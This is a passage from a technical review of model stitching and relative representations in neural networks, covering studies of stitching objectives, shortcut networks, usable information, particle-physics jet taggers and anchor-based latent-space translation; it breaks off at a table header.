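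Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, applied a stricter check, that a similarity measure should rate every layer of a network as more similar to itself than to any other layer in that network. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and stitched each network's layers to one another. Task-loss matching rated a layer as most similar to itself only 64% of the time in the ResNets and 24% in the transformers, while CKA and direct matching did so every time.

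Some of these failures may be near-ties, since many of the scores were close to 100%. But so many high scores are also a problem, because they provide little evidence about what each block represents. In the ResNets, feeding the output of the last of eight blocks back in just after the first block preserved essentially all of the accuracy, so the measure could not distinguish the two blocks.

### Colour, birdsong and noise

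Two layers of one trained network share a task and a training set, but Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched networks designed to use different information. They placed handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, on coloured backgrounds. They trained one ResNet-18 to classify the digit when the colour was random, so only shape was useful, and another to classify the colour when the digit was random. A third was trained on plain patches of colour.

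Smith and colleagues then trained and tested T on images in which each digit always had its own colour, so that either cue gave the right label. The digit network alone scored 97.8% on these images. When they replaced its layers before the first residual block with those of the colour network, accuracy rose to 99.9%. Layers from the network trained only on plain colour worked equally well.

The colour networks might still have passed on the shapes of the digits, since a layer can preserve information that its network never uses. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images. They joined the plain-colour network to a network trained on ordinary grey digits, and trained T to turn each colour into a digit class. The target scored 99.0% on its own digits, and the stitched model scored 100% on the colours at every cut.

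Another test used no source network. Smith and colleagues drew one random vector for each class and added a little noise to it thousands of times, which gave a tight cluster of vectors per class. They fed these vectors to T in place of a source network's activations, and the digit network classified them at least as accurately as it classified real images.

They tried the same idea with ResNet-50, a larger design. One target was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a repainted version of ImageNet in which texture no longer indicates the class, so a network must rely more on shape. Another recognized ten kinds of birdsong from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. For this target, T had to match ten classes of ImageNet photographs to the ten birds. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for cuts at four depths. The baseline is the unstitched target's accuracy on its own kind of data, except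 for the Stylized network, whose baseline comes from ordinary ImageNet images because it did better on them.

| Source → target | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
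| Random clusters → ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

From the third block on, random clusters were easier for the ImageNet classifier to sort than photographs.

A defender of stitching could object that most of these tests depart from the original method. Bansal and colleagues compared networks on a task that both had learned, and no one had claimed that a stitch from photographs to birdsong would be meaningful. Some of the tasks were also too easy. An untrained source also reached 100% in the plain-colour test, so the usual control with an untrained network would have shown that the result was uninformative. The first test, with coloured digits, stays closest to the original method. Shape information may still have leaked in that test, and untrained sources again beat the baseline.

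Shortcut learning casts doubt on the inference from a working stitch to functional equivalence. Networks often learn shortcuts, cues that happen to predict the label in the training data. Someone comparing two networks usually doesn't know which cues each has learned, and couldn't tell from a high stitching score that one relies on colour and the other on shape.

Smith and colleagues also challenge the use of stitching to decide which of two representations is better, because their tests gave contradictory answers. With the plain-colour network as the source, the digit network's accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.9%, which would make the colour representation better. With the roles reversed, the plain-colour network's accuracy on the same images rose from 68.6% to 98.5%, which would make the digit representation better. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%,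 so part of any gain comes from T.

### Why separate clusters are enough

All the successful sources had one thing in common: they placed the classes in well-separated clusters. A small example shows why this can be sufficient. Suppose a source that recognizes colours places red images near (0, 0), green ones near (1, 0) and blue ones near (0, 1). A target that recognizes digits places zeros near (5, 5), ones near (5, 9) and twos near (8, 5). In the images used to train T, every zero is red, every one is green and every two is blue. The affine map

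$$T(x) = x\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + (5, 5)$$

then sends the centre of each colour exactly to the centre of the right digit. A slightly unusual red image at (0.1, 0.05) lands at (5.15, 5.4), still closest to the zeros. The target's later layers give the correct digit even if the source knows nothing about shape.

In D dimensions, an affine map can send any D + 1 points in general position to any D + 1 chosen points, so ten classes need only nine dimensions, and the last layers of ResNet-18 have 512 channels. Let M be the matrix of T. If T sends a cluster's centre $\mu_k$ to $\nu_k$, it sends a nearby vector $\mu_k + \varepsilon$ to $\nu_k + \varepsilon M$. The label is correct as long as $\varepsilon M$ is small compared with the distances between the target's clusters.

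T learns which clusters to pair from the labels alone, and any other pairing would work too. Swapping the rows of the matrix above would turn green images into twos and blue images into ones. Smith and colleagues did something similar with a real network, joining a digit classifier to itself but shifting all the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. At early layers this lowered accuracy somewhat, but at later layers the stitched model matched the original. A network that distinguishes 7s from 8s must represent them differently, so this stitch succeeded by connecting representations with different content.

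They also widened the random clusters to test whether separation was the cause. At one cut in a digit classifier, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% when they doubled the noise. The classifier scored 98% on real digits, so the penalty was negative for the tighter clusters and positive for the wider ones.

When the cut is just before the final classifier, the target hardly matters. Only one linear layer of the target remains, and a linear map followed by a linear layer is equivalent to a single linear layer. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove that, under squared error, the best stitched model then has exactly the same error as the source with its own best linear output. By the same reasoning, the 88.4% for birdsong mostly measures how well an ImageNet network separates ten kinds of photograph.

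At earlier cuts, T is more constrained than in the example, because a 1×1 convolution must apply the same map at every position in the grid and several nonlinear layers follow it. This may be why the random clusters failed at the first two cuts into the ImageNet network, though Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training might have helped.

### Does direct matching avoid the problem?

One defense of stitching is that the fault lies in the training objective. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching misleads because it rewards T for any vector that leads to the right answer. They tested the "hacking" idea more directly than Hernandez and colleagues had. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's normal vectors from those it produces for unrelated images, then gave the detector T's output.

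The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen stitched vector as more unusual than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 means it can't distinguish them, and 1 means it always can. When T carried the last block's output back to the point after the first block, the score was 1.00. The target still classified the images well, even though the vectors were unlike any it normally receives. Balogh and Jelasity had started every T from the direct-matching solution, so training on the task must have pushed the vectors away from the normal range. This sometimes happened even when they joined a layer to itself, where T started as the identity map.

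Direct matching behaved better, giving high accuracy only when the stitched vectors looked normal. Its scores also followed differences in how well a linear probe could read the classes from a representation. Balogh and Jelasity checked this by reducing representations to fewer dimensions and by comparing layers across networks trained from different seeds. The rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98 across three datasets and two designs. In the dimension-reduction check, the correlation for CKA fell as low as 0.63.

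However, direct matching struggles to find corresponding layers in separately trained networks. When the stitched model's accuracy was used to choose the layer, direct matching picked the right one 66% of the time for ResNets and 12% for transformers, where random guessing among 12 layers would give about 8%. Csiszárik and colleagues had found that it can also fail between networks that differ only in their starting weights. An unusual vector also doesn't prove that the information is different, since it may be unusual only in directions that the target's later layers don't use.

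Direct matching doesn't reliably expose shortcuts either. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images to which they had added a pixel pattern whose colour revealed the class. Without the pattern, this network classified images barely better than chance. They stitched it to a network trained on normal images, using images with the pattern added so that both networks had their usual cues. At deep layers, the stitched model agreed closely with the target under every objective they tried, including direct matching. Both networks sort these images into the same ten groups, so a map that sends each group to its counterpart also has a fairly low squared error.

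### Inputs with the same source vector

Athanasiadis and colleagues instead changed the data used to train T. Two networks that rely on different cues also discard different information. The shortcut network discards almost everything in an image except the added pixels, so it represents two images with the same added pixels nearly identically, even if one shows a cat and the other shows nothing recognizable.

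Their method creates such pairs on purpose. For each training image x, it starts from random noise and adjusts it until the result, x′, has nearly the same vector as x at the source's layer i:

$$\frac{\|f_{\le i}(x') - f_{\le i}(x)\|}{\|f_{\le i}(x)\|} \le \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. T then learns to reproduce the target's response to x′, either its predictions or its internal vectors, and the final test uses normal images. Suppose x is a cat with a red pixel pattern and the source relies on the pixels. Then x′ may be little more than noise with enough red to give the same vector. The target sees no cat in it and responds accordingly, so T learns to attach the wrong response to the vector that the source also gives to real cats. If both networks rely on the same features, x′ keeps those features, the target responds to it much as it does to x, and T learns a useful map.

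Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four sources to one target trained on CIFAR-10: the target itself, a network trained from another seed, a network first trained without labels, and the shortcut network. With the new training data, agreement with the target fell with depth, more steeply for each successive source, and for the shortcut network it soon dropped to chance. As a control, they trained T on the new images with the correct labels, and accuracy stayed high. Because x and x′ share a label and almost the same source vector, badly made images alone can't explain the drop in agreement.

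The method also limited what T could learn on its own. When the stitching images contained the telltale pixels but neither network had ever seen them, an ordinary T learned to exploit them under every objective. Training on matched inputs removed most of this effect, and often nearly all of it.

In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity found that robust and non-robust networks were functionally similar when T was trained on correct labels. Robust networks are trained on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. In the new experiments, ordinary stitching again made the two kinds look compatible on unaltered images, but training on matched inputs revealed clear differences between them. It also showed that two robust networks were more alike than any other pair. One possible explanation is that each non-robust network ignores a different set of changes to an image,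 and robust training makes these sets more similar.

Neither repair settles what counts as functional equivalence. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check a method against, so they judge theirs by whether it agrees with intuition, for example that a shortcut network should score low. Different objectives also gave different results. In transformers, matching the target's predictions generally found the most similarity but also let T use more of the unfamiliar cues. The matched inputs start as noise and need not resemble photographs, so a disagreement about them may matter for understanding how two networks work without ever affecting their answers to real images. Requiring networks to ignore the same things is a stricter definition of equivalence than requiring their parts to be interchangeable, and the choice depends on the purpose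 of the comparison.

### Information about which task?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the definition relative to a task. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the two networks' representations of the same input, and Y the label. The two representations count as functionally similar for this task when neither has anything to add to the other about the label:

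$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(Z_1; Y \mid Z_2) = 0.$$

The first term, a conditional mutual information, is how much $Z_2$ adds to what $Z_1$ already tells us about the label. The second is the same quantity with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ swapped. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if each network's later layers make the best possible use of its own representation, the first term is zero exactly when $Z_1$ stitches perfectly into the second network. Functional similarity therefore requires a perfect stitch in each direction. A perfect stitch in only one direction shows that the source has all the label information the target has, but the source may have more.

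This result assumes that T can be any function. For a limited family of stitching layers, Almudévar and Ortega replace ordinary information with usable information, which counts only what a given class of predictors can extract. Let $h_2$ be the second network's frozen later layers, s a stitching layer from the allowed family $\mathcal{S}$, and CE the average classification loss. The usable information that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$ is then

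$$\max\left(0,\; \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{CE}(h_2 \circ s(Z_1)) - \mathrm{CE}(h_2(Z_2))\right).$$

This is the stitching penalty from before, measured in loss instead of errors and with negative values counted as zero.

Restricting T to affine maps helps explain the lopsided pattern that Hernandez and colleagues found. A network computes its later layers from its earlier ones, so an early layer has all the information in a later one, and an unrestricted T could compute the missing layers. An affine T can't, so stitching forward fails. Stitching backward can succeed because the late layer still has the label information, even if it has lost much else about the image.

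In 12,459 comparisons of layers from 58 image classifiers, Almudévar and Ortega found that accuracy was often similar in both stitching directions but differed widely for many pairs. Testing both directions would reveal such differences, but it would not distinguish the colour network from the digit network, because they pass in both directions. On images where each digit has its own colour, stitching from the digit network into the colour network also gave 100% accuracy, the same as the colour network scores alone. By this definition, the two networks are correctly classed as functionally similar with respect to the label, because either cue completely determines it.

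A more detailed task can separate representations that look similar on a coarse one. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a fine-grained task carries over to any coarser task derived from it, but not the reverse. They confirmed the pattern on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 larger groups. With few exceptions, networks looked at least as similar on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes. For coloured digits, the task could be to identify both colour and digit, with the two varying independently to make 100 combinations. A source representation that kept only the colour would not be enough for this task. Reconstructing the input is the most demanding task, so two representations that are similar on it are similar on every task whose answer depends only on the input.

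### From similar geometry to a working stitch

If a working stitch doesn't imply similar geometry, similar geometry may still guarantee a working stitch. Insulla and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear stitching layers and squared error. Let $R_g$ be the target's own error, and let E be the average squared error left over after the best linear prediction of the target's vectors from the source's. Suppose also that the target's later layers never stretch the distance between two vectors by more than a factor of $\kappa$. The error of the best stitched model is then at most

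$$R_g + \kappa^2 E + 2\kappa\sqrt{E\,R_g} = \left(\sqrt{R_g} + \kappa\sqrt{E}\right)^2.$$

With $R_g = 0.04$, $E = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 1$, the bound is $(0.2 + 0.1)^2 = 0.09$. With $\kappa = 5$, it is 0.49, which guarantees very little. $\kappa$ can be large when many layers follow the cut, so the bound may be weak at shallow cuts.

Insulla and colleagues express E in terms of a form of kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, and E falls as this alignment rises. However, a high CKA score alone does not ensure a low E. In the cat, dog and truck example, the CKA between models A and D was 0.997, although D had lost the coordinate that separates the cat from the dog. Predicting A's vectors from D's leaves E at 2/3, because the prediction is off by 1 in that coordinate for both animals. The bound is then too loose to guarantee that A's later layers can still distinguish the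 two.

Geometric alignment guarantees that a good stitch exists, but the random clusters show that one can also exist without alignment.

### Why a failed stitch is ambiguous

Stitching might still be useful for showing that two networks differ, and Balogh and Jelasity recommend task-loss matching for this purpose. If a stitch fails even with such a permissive objective, the representations seem incompatible, though the failure can also come from how the stitch was built or trained. Mai and colleagues, for instance, doubled the accuracy of one stitch by changing only how they trained T.

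A particle physics study shows how large this effect can be. High-energy particle collisions produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. A jet tagger is a classifier that identifies what produced a jet, such as a top quark. In *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) compared two transformer taggers of the same design. ParT reads the individual particles, while Lund-ParT reads the steps by which the jet splits into smaller parts, following only the main branch.

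They measured background rejection, the number of ordinary jets for each one that the tagger mistakes for a top quark, at the threshold where it accepts half of the real top jets. ParT reached 291 and Lund-ParT 136. Because the two networks read sequences of different lengths, T passed a single summary vector from one to the other. The table shows the percentage of the source's own background rejection that each stitched model kept when the cut came after the first, third or fifth of six attention blocks.

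| Source → target | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParT → ParT | 29 | 56 | 93 |
| ParT → Lund-ParT | 20 | 50 | 91 |
| Lund-ParT → Lund-ParT | 88 | 95 | 99 |
| Lund-ParT → ParT | 94 | 98 | 100 |

Stitching ParT into Lund-ParT after block 1 lost 80% of ParT's performance, but stitching ParT to itself at the same cut lost 71%. Most of the loss comes from the join, which replaces a whole sequence with a single vector that ParT's later blocks have not learned to use. The 80% loss alone is therefore not strong evidence that the networks are incompatible. Only the difference between the cross-model stitch and the self-stitch at the same cut could reflect a difference between the models.

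The bottom row is misleading in another way. Lund-ParT stitched into ParT reached a rejection of only 128 to 136, less than half of ParT's 291. The stitch failed by ParT's standard, but it kept nearly all of Lund-ParT's own rejection, and slightly more than Lund-ParT kept when stitched to itself. Rai and Ganguly conclude that Lund-ParT's representation lacks information and that its later layers are not to blame. When they gave Lund-ParT the complete tree of splittings instead of the main branch, its own rejection rose to 248, and stitching it into ParT after block 5 gave 242. This is good evidence for their diagnosis, because they had predicted the improvement from what the main branch leaves out.

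Whether a stitch counts as a success also depends on the score. Every stitched model kept at least 97.7% of its target's AUC, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks examples. The same ParT to Lund-ParT stitch after block 1 would thus count as a success by AUC but a failure by background rejection.

### What each outcome licenses

If a stitch trained on labels works in one direction, the source's vectors separate the classes in the test data, in a form that T and the target's later layers can use. At late cuts, a linear probe on the source would show much the same thing. The two networks may still use different cues, and may disagree on data where those cues indicate different classes.

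The conclusion is stronger if an untrained source fails at the same cut, if stitches work in both directions, and if the task is detailed enough to separate the cues of interest. Training T without labels also helps, because training with labels can match clusters that have nothing else in common. Methods for unpaired data don't even use information about which vectors correspond, so their successes need a different explanation. Showing that two networks are also insensitive to the same things requires a test such as that of Athanasiadis and colleagues.

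A failed stitch is evidence against compatibility only if a self-stitch at the same cut succeeds and T also fails with other starting points and training objectives. The source must also perform well on the task by itself, since T cannot supply information that the source lacks. Even then, the failure rules out only the kind of map tried. A more flexible T might succeed, but it might also do part of the task itself.

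## Translation through shared reference points

A stitching layer trained on labels works only for the pair of networks it was trained for. Anchors, which are reference inputs shared by both networks, can connect networks without training such a layer. If two networks arrange their inputs alike, an input's similarities to the anchors should be nearly the same in both. *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) uses these similarities as a new description of the input, called the relative representation.

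### Definition and a worked example

Let $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ be the vectors that a network gives to K anchors. The relative representation of a vector x is

$$r(x) = [\cos(x, a_1), \ldots, \cos(x, a_K)], \qquad \cos(x, a) = \frac{x \cdot a}{\|x\|\,\|a\|}.$$

The relative representation of a point x consists of its cosine similarities to K anchors, so it has K numbers regardless of how many dimensions the latent space has. Rotating and rescaling the space replaces every vector v with cvQ, where Q is orthogonal and c is positive. For each anchor a, the dot product becomes $c^2\,xQQ^\top a^\top = c^2\,(x \cdot a)$ and the product of the lengths becomes $c^2\,\|x\|\,\|a\|$, so the cosine stays the same.

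In the earlier example, take the cat and the truck as anchors and describe the dog by them. Model A has the cat at (2, 1), the dog at (2, −1) and the truck at (−4, 0), so

$$r_A(\text{dog}) = \left[\frac{4 - 1}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5},\; \frac{-8}{4\sqrt5}\right] = [0.6,\; -0.894].$$

Model B has the same points rotated by 90 degrees, with the cat at (−1, 2), the dog at (1, 2) and the truck at (0, −4). The dog's dot products with the cat and the truck are still 3 and −8, so its relative representation is still [0.6, −0.894].

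Stretching the space along one axis does change the dog's relative representation. In model C, which has A's points with the second coordinate multiplied by four, it becomes [−0.6, −0.447], as if the dog pointed away from the cat. Shifting all of A's vectors by (3, 0) also changes it, to [0.923, −0.981]. Subtracting the average vector first would undo the shift, but Moschella and colleagues instead rely on the normalization layers in most networks to keep the vectors roughly centred.

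Cosine similarity also ignores length, so (2, −1) and (4, −2) have the same relative representation. Using too few anchors loses information too. With the truck as the only anchor, the cat and the dog would both be represented by −0.894, because they lie at equal angles on either side of it.

### Zero-shot stitching

The encoder is the part of a network that produces vectors, and the decoder is the part that uses them. Moschella and colleagues convert an encoder's vectors into relative ones and train a decoder, such as a classifier, on the result. To attach another encoder, they run the same anchors through it, compute cosines from its own vectors, and pass these to the decoder. They call the method zero-shot stitching because no weights change. The decoder must have been trained on relative vectors, which lowers its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) slightly, from 87.9% to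 87.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.9% to 66.7% on CIFAR-100.

Word embeddings allow a direct check of whether relative vectors agree between models. Moschella and colleagues took about 20,000 English words from FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different text, and chose 300 words at random as anchors. For each word, they ranked the relative vectors from one model by their similarity to the word's relative vector from the other. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. With the original vectors it was zero. The neighbourhoods agreed less well, with a word's ten nearest neighbours in each model sharing about five words on average.

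Moschella and colleagues trained autoencoders five times on each of four image datasets, using different random seeds, and joined encoders and decoders from different runs. This raised the average reconstruction error from 1.6 to 100.6 with ordinary vectors, but only from 2.8 to 8.2 with relative vectors. By the paper's own figures, relative vectors reduced the stitched error by a factor of 5 to 35, depending on the dataset and the type of autoencoder, though Moschella and colleagues describe the improvement as up to two orders of magnitude.

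The next test joined each of four different kinds of pretrained language model to classifiers trained on the other models' representations. The table gives average F1 scores in percent.

| Task | Ordinary, unstitched | Ordinary, stitched | Relative, unstitched | Relative, stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (TREC) | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| Topic (DBpedia) | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
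| Amazon reviews, 2 classes | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| Amazon reviews, 5 classes | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

Stitching with ordinary vectors is no better than guessing. Relative vectors recover much of the loss, but a drop of 12 to 17 points remains. The results vary a lot between pairs of models, with a standard deviation of 21 points on DBpedia.

Stitching results are similarly uneven for image models. On the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, a classifier trained on a base-sized vision transformer scored 91.9% with its own encoder and 84.3% with a small transformer's encoder. A classifier trained on RexNet, a convolutional network, fell from 80.2% to 55.0% when given the base transformer's vectors. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the unstitched models scored 73% to 82% and the stitched ones 31% to 62%.

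The anchors can also be matched pairs instead of identical inputs. In a test with Amazon reviews, each language had its own language model, and the anchors were English reviews paired with their machine translations. A classifier trained only on English reviews to tell good ratings from bad ones scored 82.8% on Spanish reviews, 78.5% on French and 65.7% on Japanese, compared with 90.1% on English. With ordinary vectors, it scored 44% to 54%.

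*ReLATE* (2026) lists later work that uses relative representations to combine the predictions of different language models, reuse parts of reinforcement learning agents in new settings, and let devices with different models exchange compressed messages.

### How many anchors, and which

More anchors generally improve performance. With a frozen image encoder, Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose steadily as they added anchors. RexNet was the only image model in their stitching test whose vectors had more dimensions than there were anchors, and classifiers trained on it lost the most performance when stitched. Adding anchors helps less reliably when the encoder trains together with the decoder, and it sometimes made that training unstable.

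For the word embeddings, anchors spread far apart or near the centres of clusters did about as well as anchors picked at random. Using only the most frequent words did worse, lowering the mean reciprocal rank in one direction from 0.94 to 0.84. Anchors also don't need to resemble the task data. When 768 sentences from Wikipedia replaced the translated reviews, the English classifier still scored 78.5% on Spanish and slightly more than before on Japanese, though French fell to 70.4%.

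### Growing anchors from a few known pairs

Hundreds of matched pairs may be hard to obtain. Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, start from 15 known pairs and find another 285. They first choose 285 more anchors in one space, X. Their counterparts in the other space, Y, are unknown, so they begin as random vectors. The method then repeats two steps:

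1. Compute relative representations in both spaces, and use the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast way of finding an approximate one-to-one matching, to estimate which points in X and Y correspond.
2. Adjust the unknown anchors so that the matched points have more similar relative representations.

At the end, each adjusted anchor is replaced by the nearest real data point in Y.

On the two sets of word vectors, the 15 pairs alone gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.11 to 0.15. The expanded set gave 0.99, higher than the 0.94 to 0.98 from 300 true pairs. The expanded set can outperform true pairs because the method picks anchors for how well they align the two spaces, whether or not they are exact counterparts. For two vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the expanded set scored 0.23 and 0.28, against 0.27 and 0.28 for the true pairs.

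These image scores are low even with true pairs, although the two transformers are the same base and small models that worked well together in the classification test. Their latent spaces are apparently similar in how they group images into broad classes, but much less similar in how they arrange the images within a class. A good classification score after stitching requires only that the broad classes match.

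Cannistraci and colleagues also predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews across languages. An English classifier applied to Spanish reviews had an F1 score of 0.44 with 15 anchors, 0.48 with the expanded set and 0.51 with 300 true pairs. In the opposite direction, the scores were 0.41, 0.46 and 0.50. The expanded set therefore recovered a little over half of the F1 lost by using 15 anchors instead of 300. Some of that loss is not due to translation, because the English classifier's score on English reviews also fell from 0.64 to 0.50 with only 15 anchors.

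The method still needs its 15 pairs. Some later methods try to do without any, by matching the centres of clusters.

### When the right invariance is unknown

Cosine similarity suits two spaces that differ by a rotation and a change of scale, but researchers often don't know how the spaces differ. Euclidean distance to the anchors stays the same under a shift or a rotation. Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates) and Chebyshev distance (the largest of those differences) stay the same under a shift or a reordering of the coordinates, but generally not under a rotation.

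*From Bricks to Bridges* (Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) compared models with different random seeds, designs and datasets and found that no single similarity measure always made their relative representations most alike. The method therefore computes a representation with each of the four measures, passes each one through a small trainable layer and adds the results. These layers are trained with the decoder, so attaching a new encoder still requires no training. The table gives accuracy after stitching, in percent. Cora is a network of scientific papers, which the models classify by subject.

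| Test | Cosine | Euclidean | Manhattan | Chebyshev | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLIP encoder | 52 | 53 | 53 | 27 | 58 |
| TREC, ALBERT encoder | 54 | 60 | 65 | 29 | 65 |
| Cora, different seeds | 53 | 27 | 26 | 12 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100, RexNet into a vision transformer | 50 | 38 | 24 | 21 | 45 |

The combination usually equals or beats the best single measure, and on Cora it is far better. In the last row, however, adding the three weaker measures to cosine similarity reduced accuracy. When Cannistraci and colleagues instead blended the four with an attention layer, the same pair scored only 17%, but retraining just the weights that control the blend raised this to 75%. The four measures had captured the useful information, but it was hard to know how much weight to give each one without seeing the new encoder.

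They also report a stitching index, the stitched accuracy divided by the unstitched accuracy. On Cora, both the combination and Chebyshev distance alone have a perfect index of 1.00. But Chebyshev's accuracy is only 12%, about what guessing among Cora's seven subjects would give, so the index is of little use without the accuracy.

### Mapping directly between two spaces

All the methods so far need a decoder trained on relative vectors, which rules out most existing models. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella et al., 2023) uses the anchors to fit a map from one latent space to the other, so the target's original decoder can take the result as input. The method pads the shorter vectors with zeros if the dimensions differ, rescales each coordinate to zero mean and unit variance, and fits either an affine map or the Procrustes rotation.

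The experiments covered every combination of encoder and linear classifier from six image models and several language models, with about as many anchors as the vectors have dimensions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Unstitched | Relative | Affine | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 80 | 92 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 76 | 30 | 68 | 71 |
| MNIST | 96 | 50 | 94 | 91 |
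| TREC | 87 | 36 | 82 | 79 |
| DBpedia | 78 | 16 | 66 | 66 |

Direct maps do much better than relative representations here. Part of the gap may be due to the set-up, since Moschella and colleagues had earlier reached 76% on TREC with relative vectors, using different classifiers and fewer models. But the direct maps also score close to the unstitched models. A pure rotation does about as well as an affine map, which suggests that these pretrained models differ mostly by a rotation once each coordinate has been rescaled.

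Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the latent spaces of independently trained autoencoders differ by more than a rotation. For two autoencoders trained on MNIST from different seeds, the cosine similarity between translated and true vectors was 0.94 with an affine map and 0.90 with a rotation, although the reconstructed images were almost equally good with either map.

The maps also work between text and images. On a collection of news articles with photographs, classifiers trained on the photographs often did better on translated text vectors than on the photographs themselves. As in ordinary stitching, a better source can improve a weaker target, and an article's text probably contains more information about its topic than its photograph does.

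Direct translation requires fitting a separate map for each ordered pair of models, using the anchor vectors from both. Ten models would need 90 maps, whereas relative representations need only one conversion per model.

### Decoding back from relative space

It is possible to keep the shared relative space and still use existing decoders. In Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, the source's anchors encode a vector into relative space and the target's anchors decode it. If the rows of $A_X$ and $A_Y$ are the anchors' vectors in the two spaces, scaled to length one, then

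$$r = xA_X^\top, \qquad y = r\,(A_Y^\top)^{-1},$$

where x also has length one and a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse if the matrix is not square.

In the worked example, the dog's relative representation in A is [0.6, −0.894]. Model B's cat and truck, scaled to length one, are (−0.447, 0.894) and (0, −1). The truck's equation, $-y_2 = -0.894$, gives $y_2 = 0.894$. The cat's equation, $-0.447\,y_1 + 0.894\,y_2 = 0.6$, then gives $y_1 = 0.447$. The result, (0.447, 0.894), has the same direction as B's dog vector, (1, 2), but that vector's original length is lost.

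The method rescales translated vectors to a length typical of the target space and relies on the decoder being insensitive to any remaining error in length. Scaling the input to a linear classifier with no offsets never changes its prediction, since doubling the input, for example, doubles every class score and leaves the same one highest. Maiorca and colleagues found that small networks with ReLU or tanh units are also approximately insensitive to scale.

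Inverting the anchors can magnify errors. With two anchors in a plane, an error of 0.01 in one similarity moves the decoded vector by 0.01 if the anchors are at right angles, but by about 0.11 if they are 5 degrees apart. Maiorca and colleagues therefore discard anchors that point in nearly the same or opposite directions, repeat this from several random starts and average the decoded vectors. Accuracy depended more on a stable inverse than on the number of anchors.

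Stitching through shared reference points lowered average accuracy from 95% to 92% on CIFAR-10, from 82% to 62% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and from 87% to 73% on TREC. Except on CIFAR-10, these drops are larger than those with direct maps, although the sets of models were not identical. However, using shared reference points means that no one needs access to both models at once, and one can choose the target after encoding the data.

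In the paper, sentences translated from the space of a Spanish, French or Japanese language model into that of an English one had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the correct English vectors. But different sentences in the English model have an average similarity of 0.93 with each other, so 0.97 alone doesn't show that the method found the right sentence.

### Learned anchors and whitened similarity

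Language models and vision transformers often spread their vectors much more widely in some directions than in others, and cosine similarity is sensitive to this. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) change both the similarity measure and the anchors.

Their measure, the whitened inner product, first rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. With mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

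$$s(x, a) = (x - \mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)^\top.$$

Any invertible affine map leaves this unchanged. If every vector v becomes vM + b, the centred vectors are multiplied by M and the covariance becomes $M^\top \Sigma M$, so

$$(x - \mu)M\,M^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}(M^\top)^{-1}\,M^\top(a - \mu)^\top = s(x, a).$$

The dog is now [−1, −1] in both models A and C, which cosine similarity could not reconcile. But the dog is also as similar to the truck as to the cat, because whitening three points in a plane always puts them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Kornblith and colleagues found the same problem in similarity scores that are unaffected by stretching. Svendsen and colleagues reduce it by blending the covariance with one that is equal in all directions, which makes the invariance slightly inexact.

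The learned anchors are weighted averages of many paired inputs. The weights are the same for every model, so an anchor that is 30% one photograph and 70% another is that same mix in each model. Averaging cancels some of the quirks in how each model places single inputs. Training chooses weights that spread the anchors out and, if several models are available, make the models' relative representations agree. The model used for testing is excluded from this training.

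With 300 anchors, the method outperformed the baseline of random anchors with cosine similarity for every pair of models tested. The table gives some of the F1 scores, in percent, for the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 and for two-class Amazon reviews.

| Encoder → classifier | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened | Encoder's own classifier, ordinary vectors |
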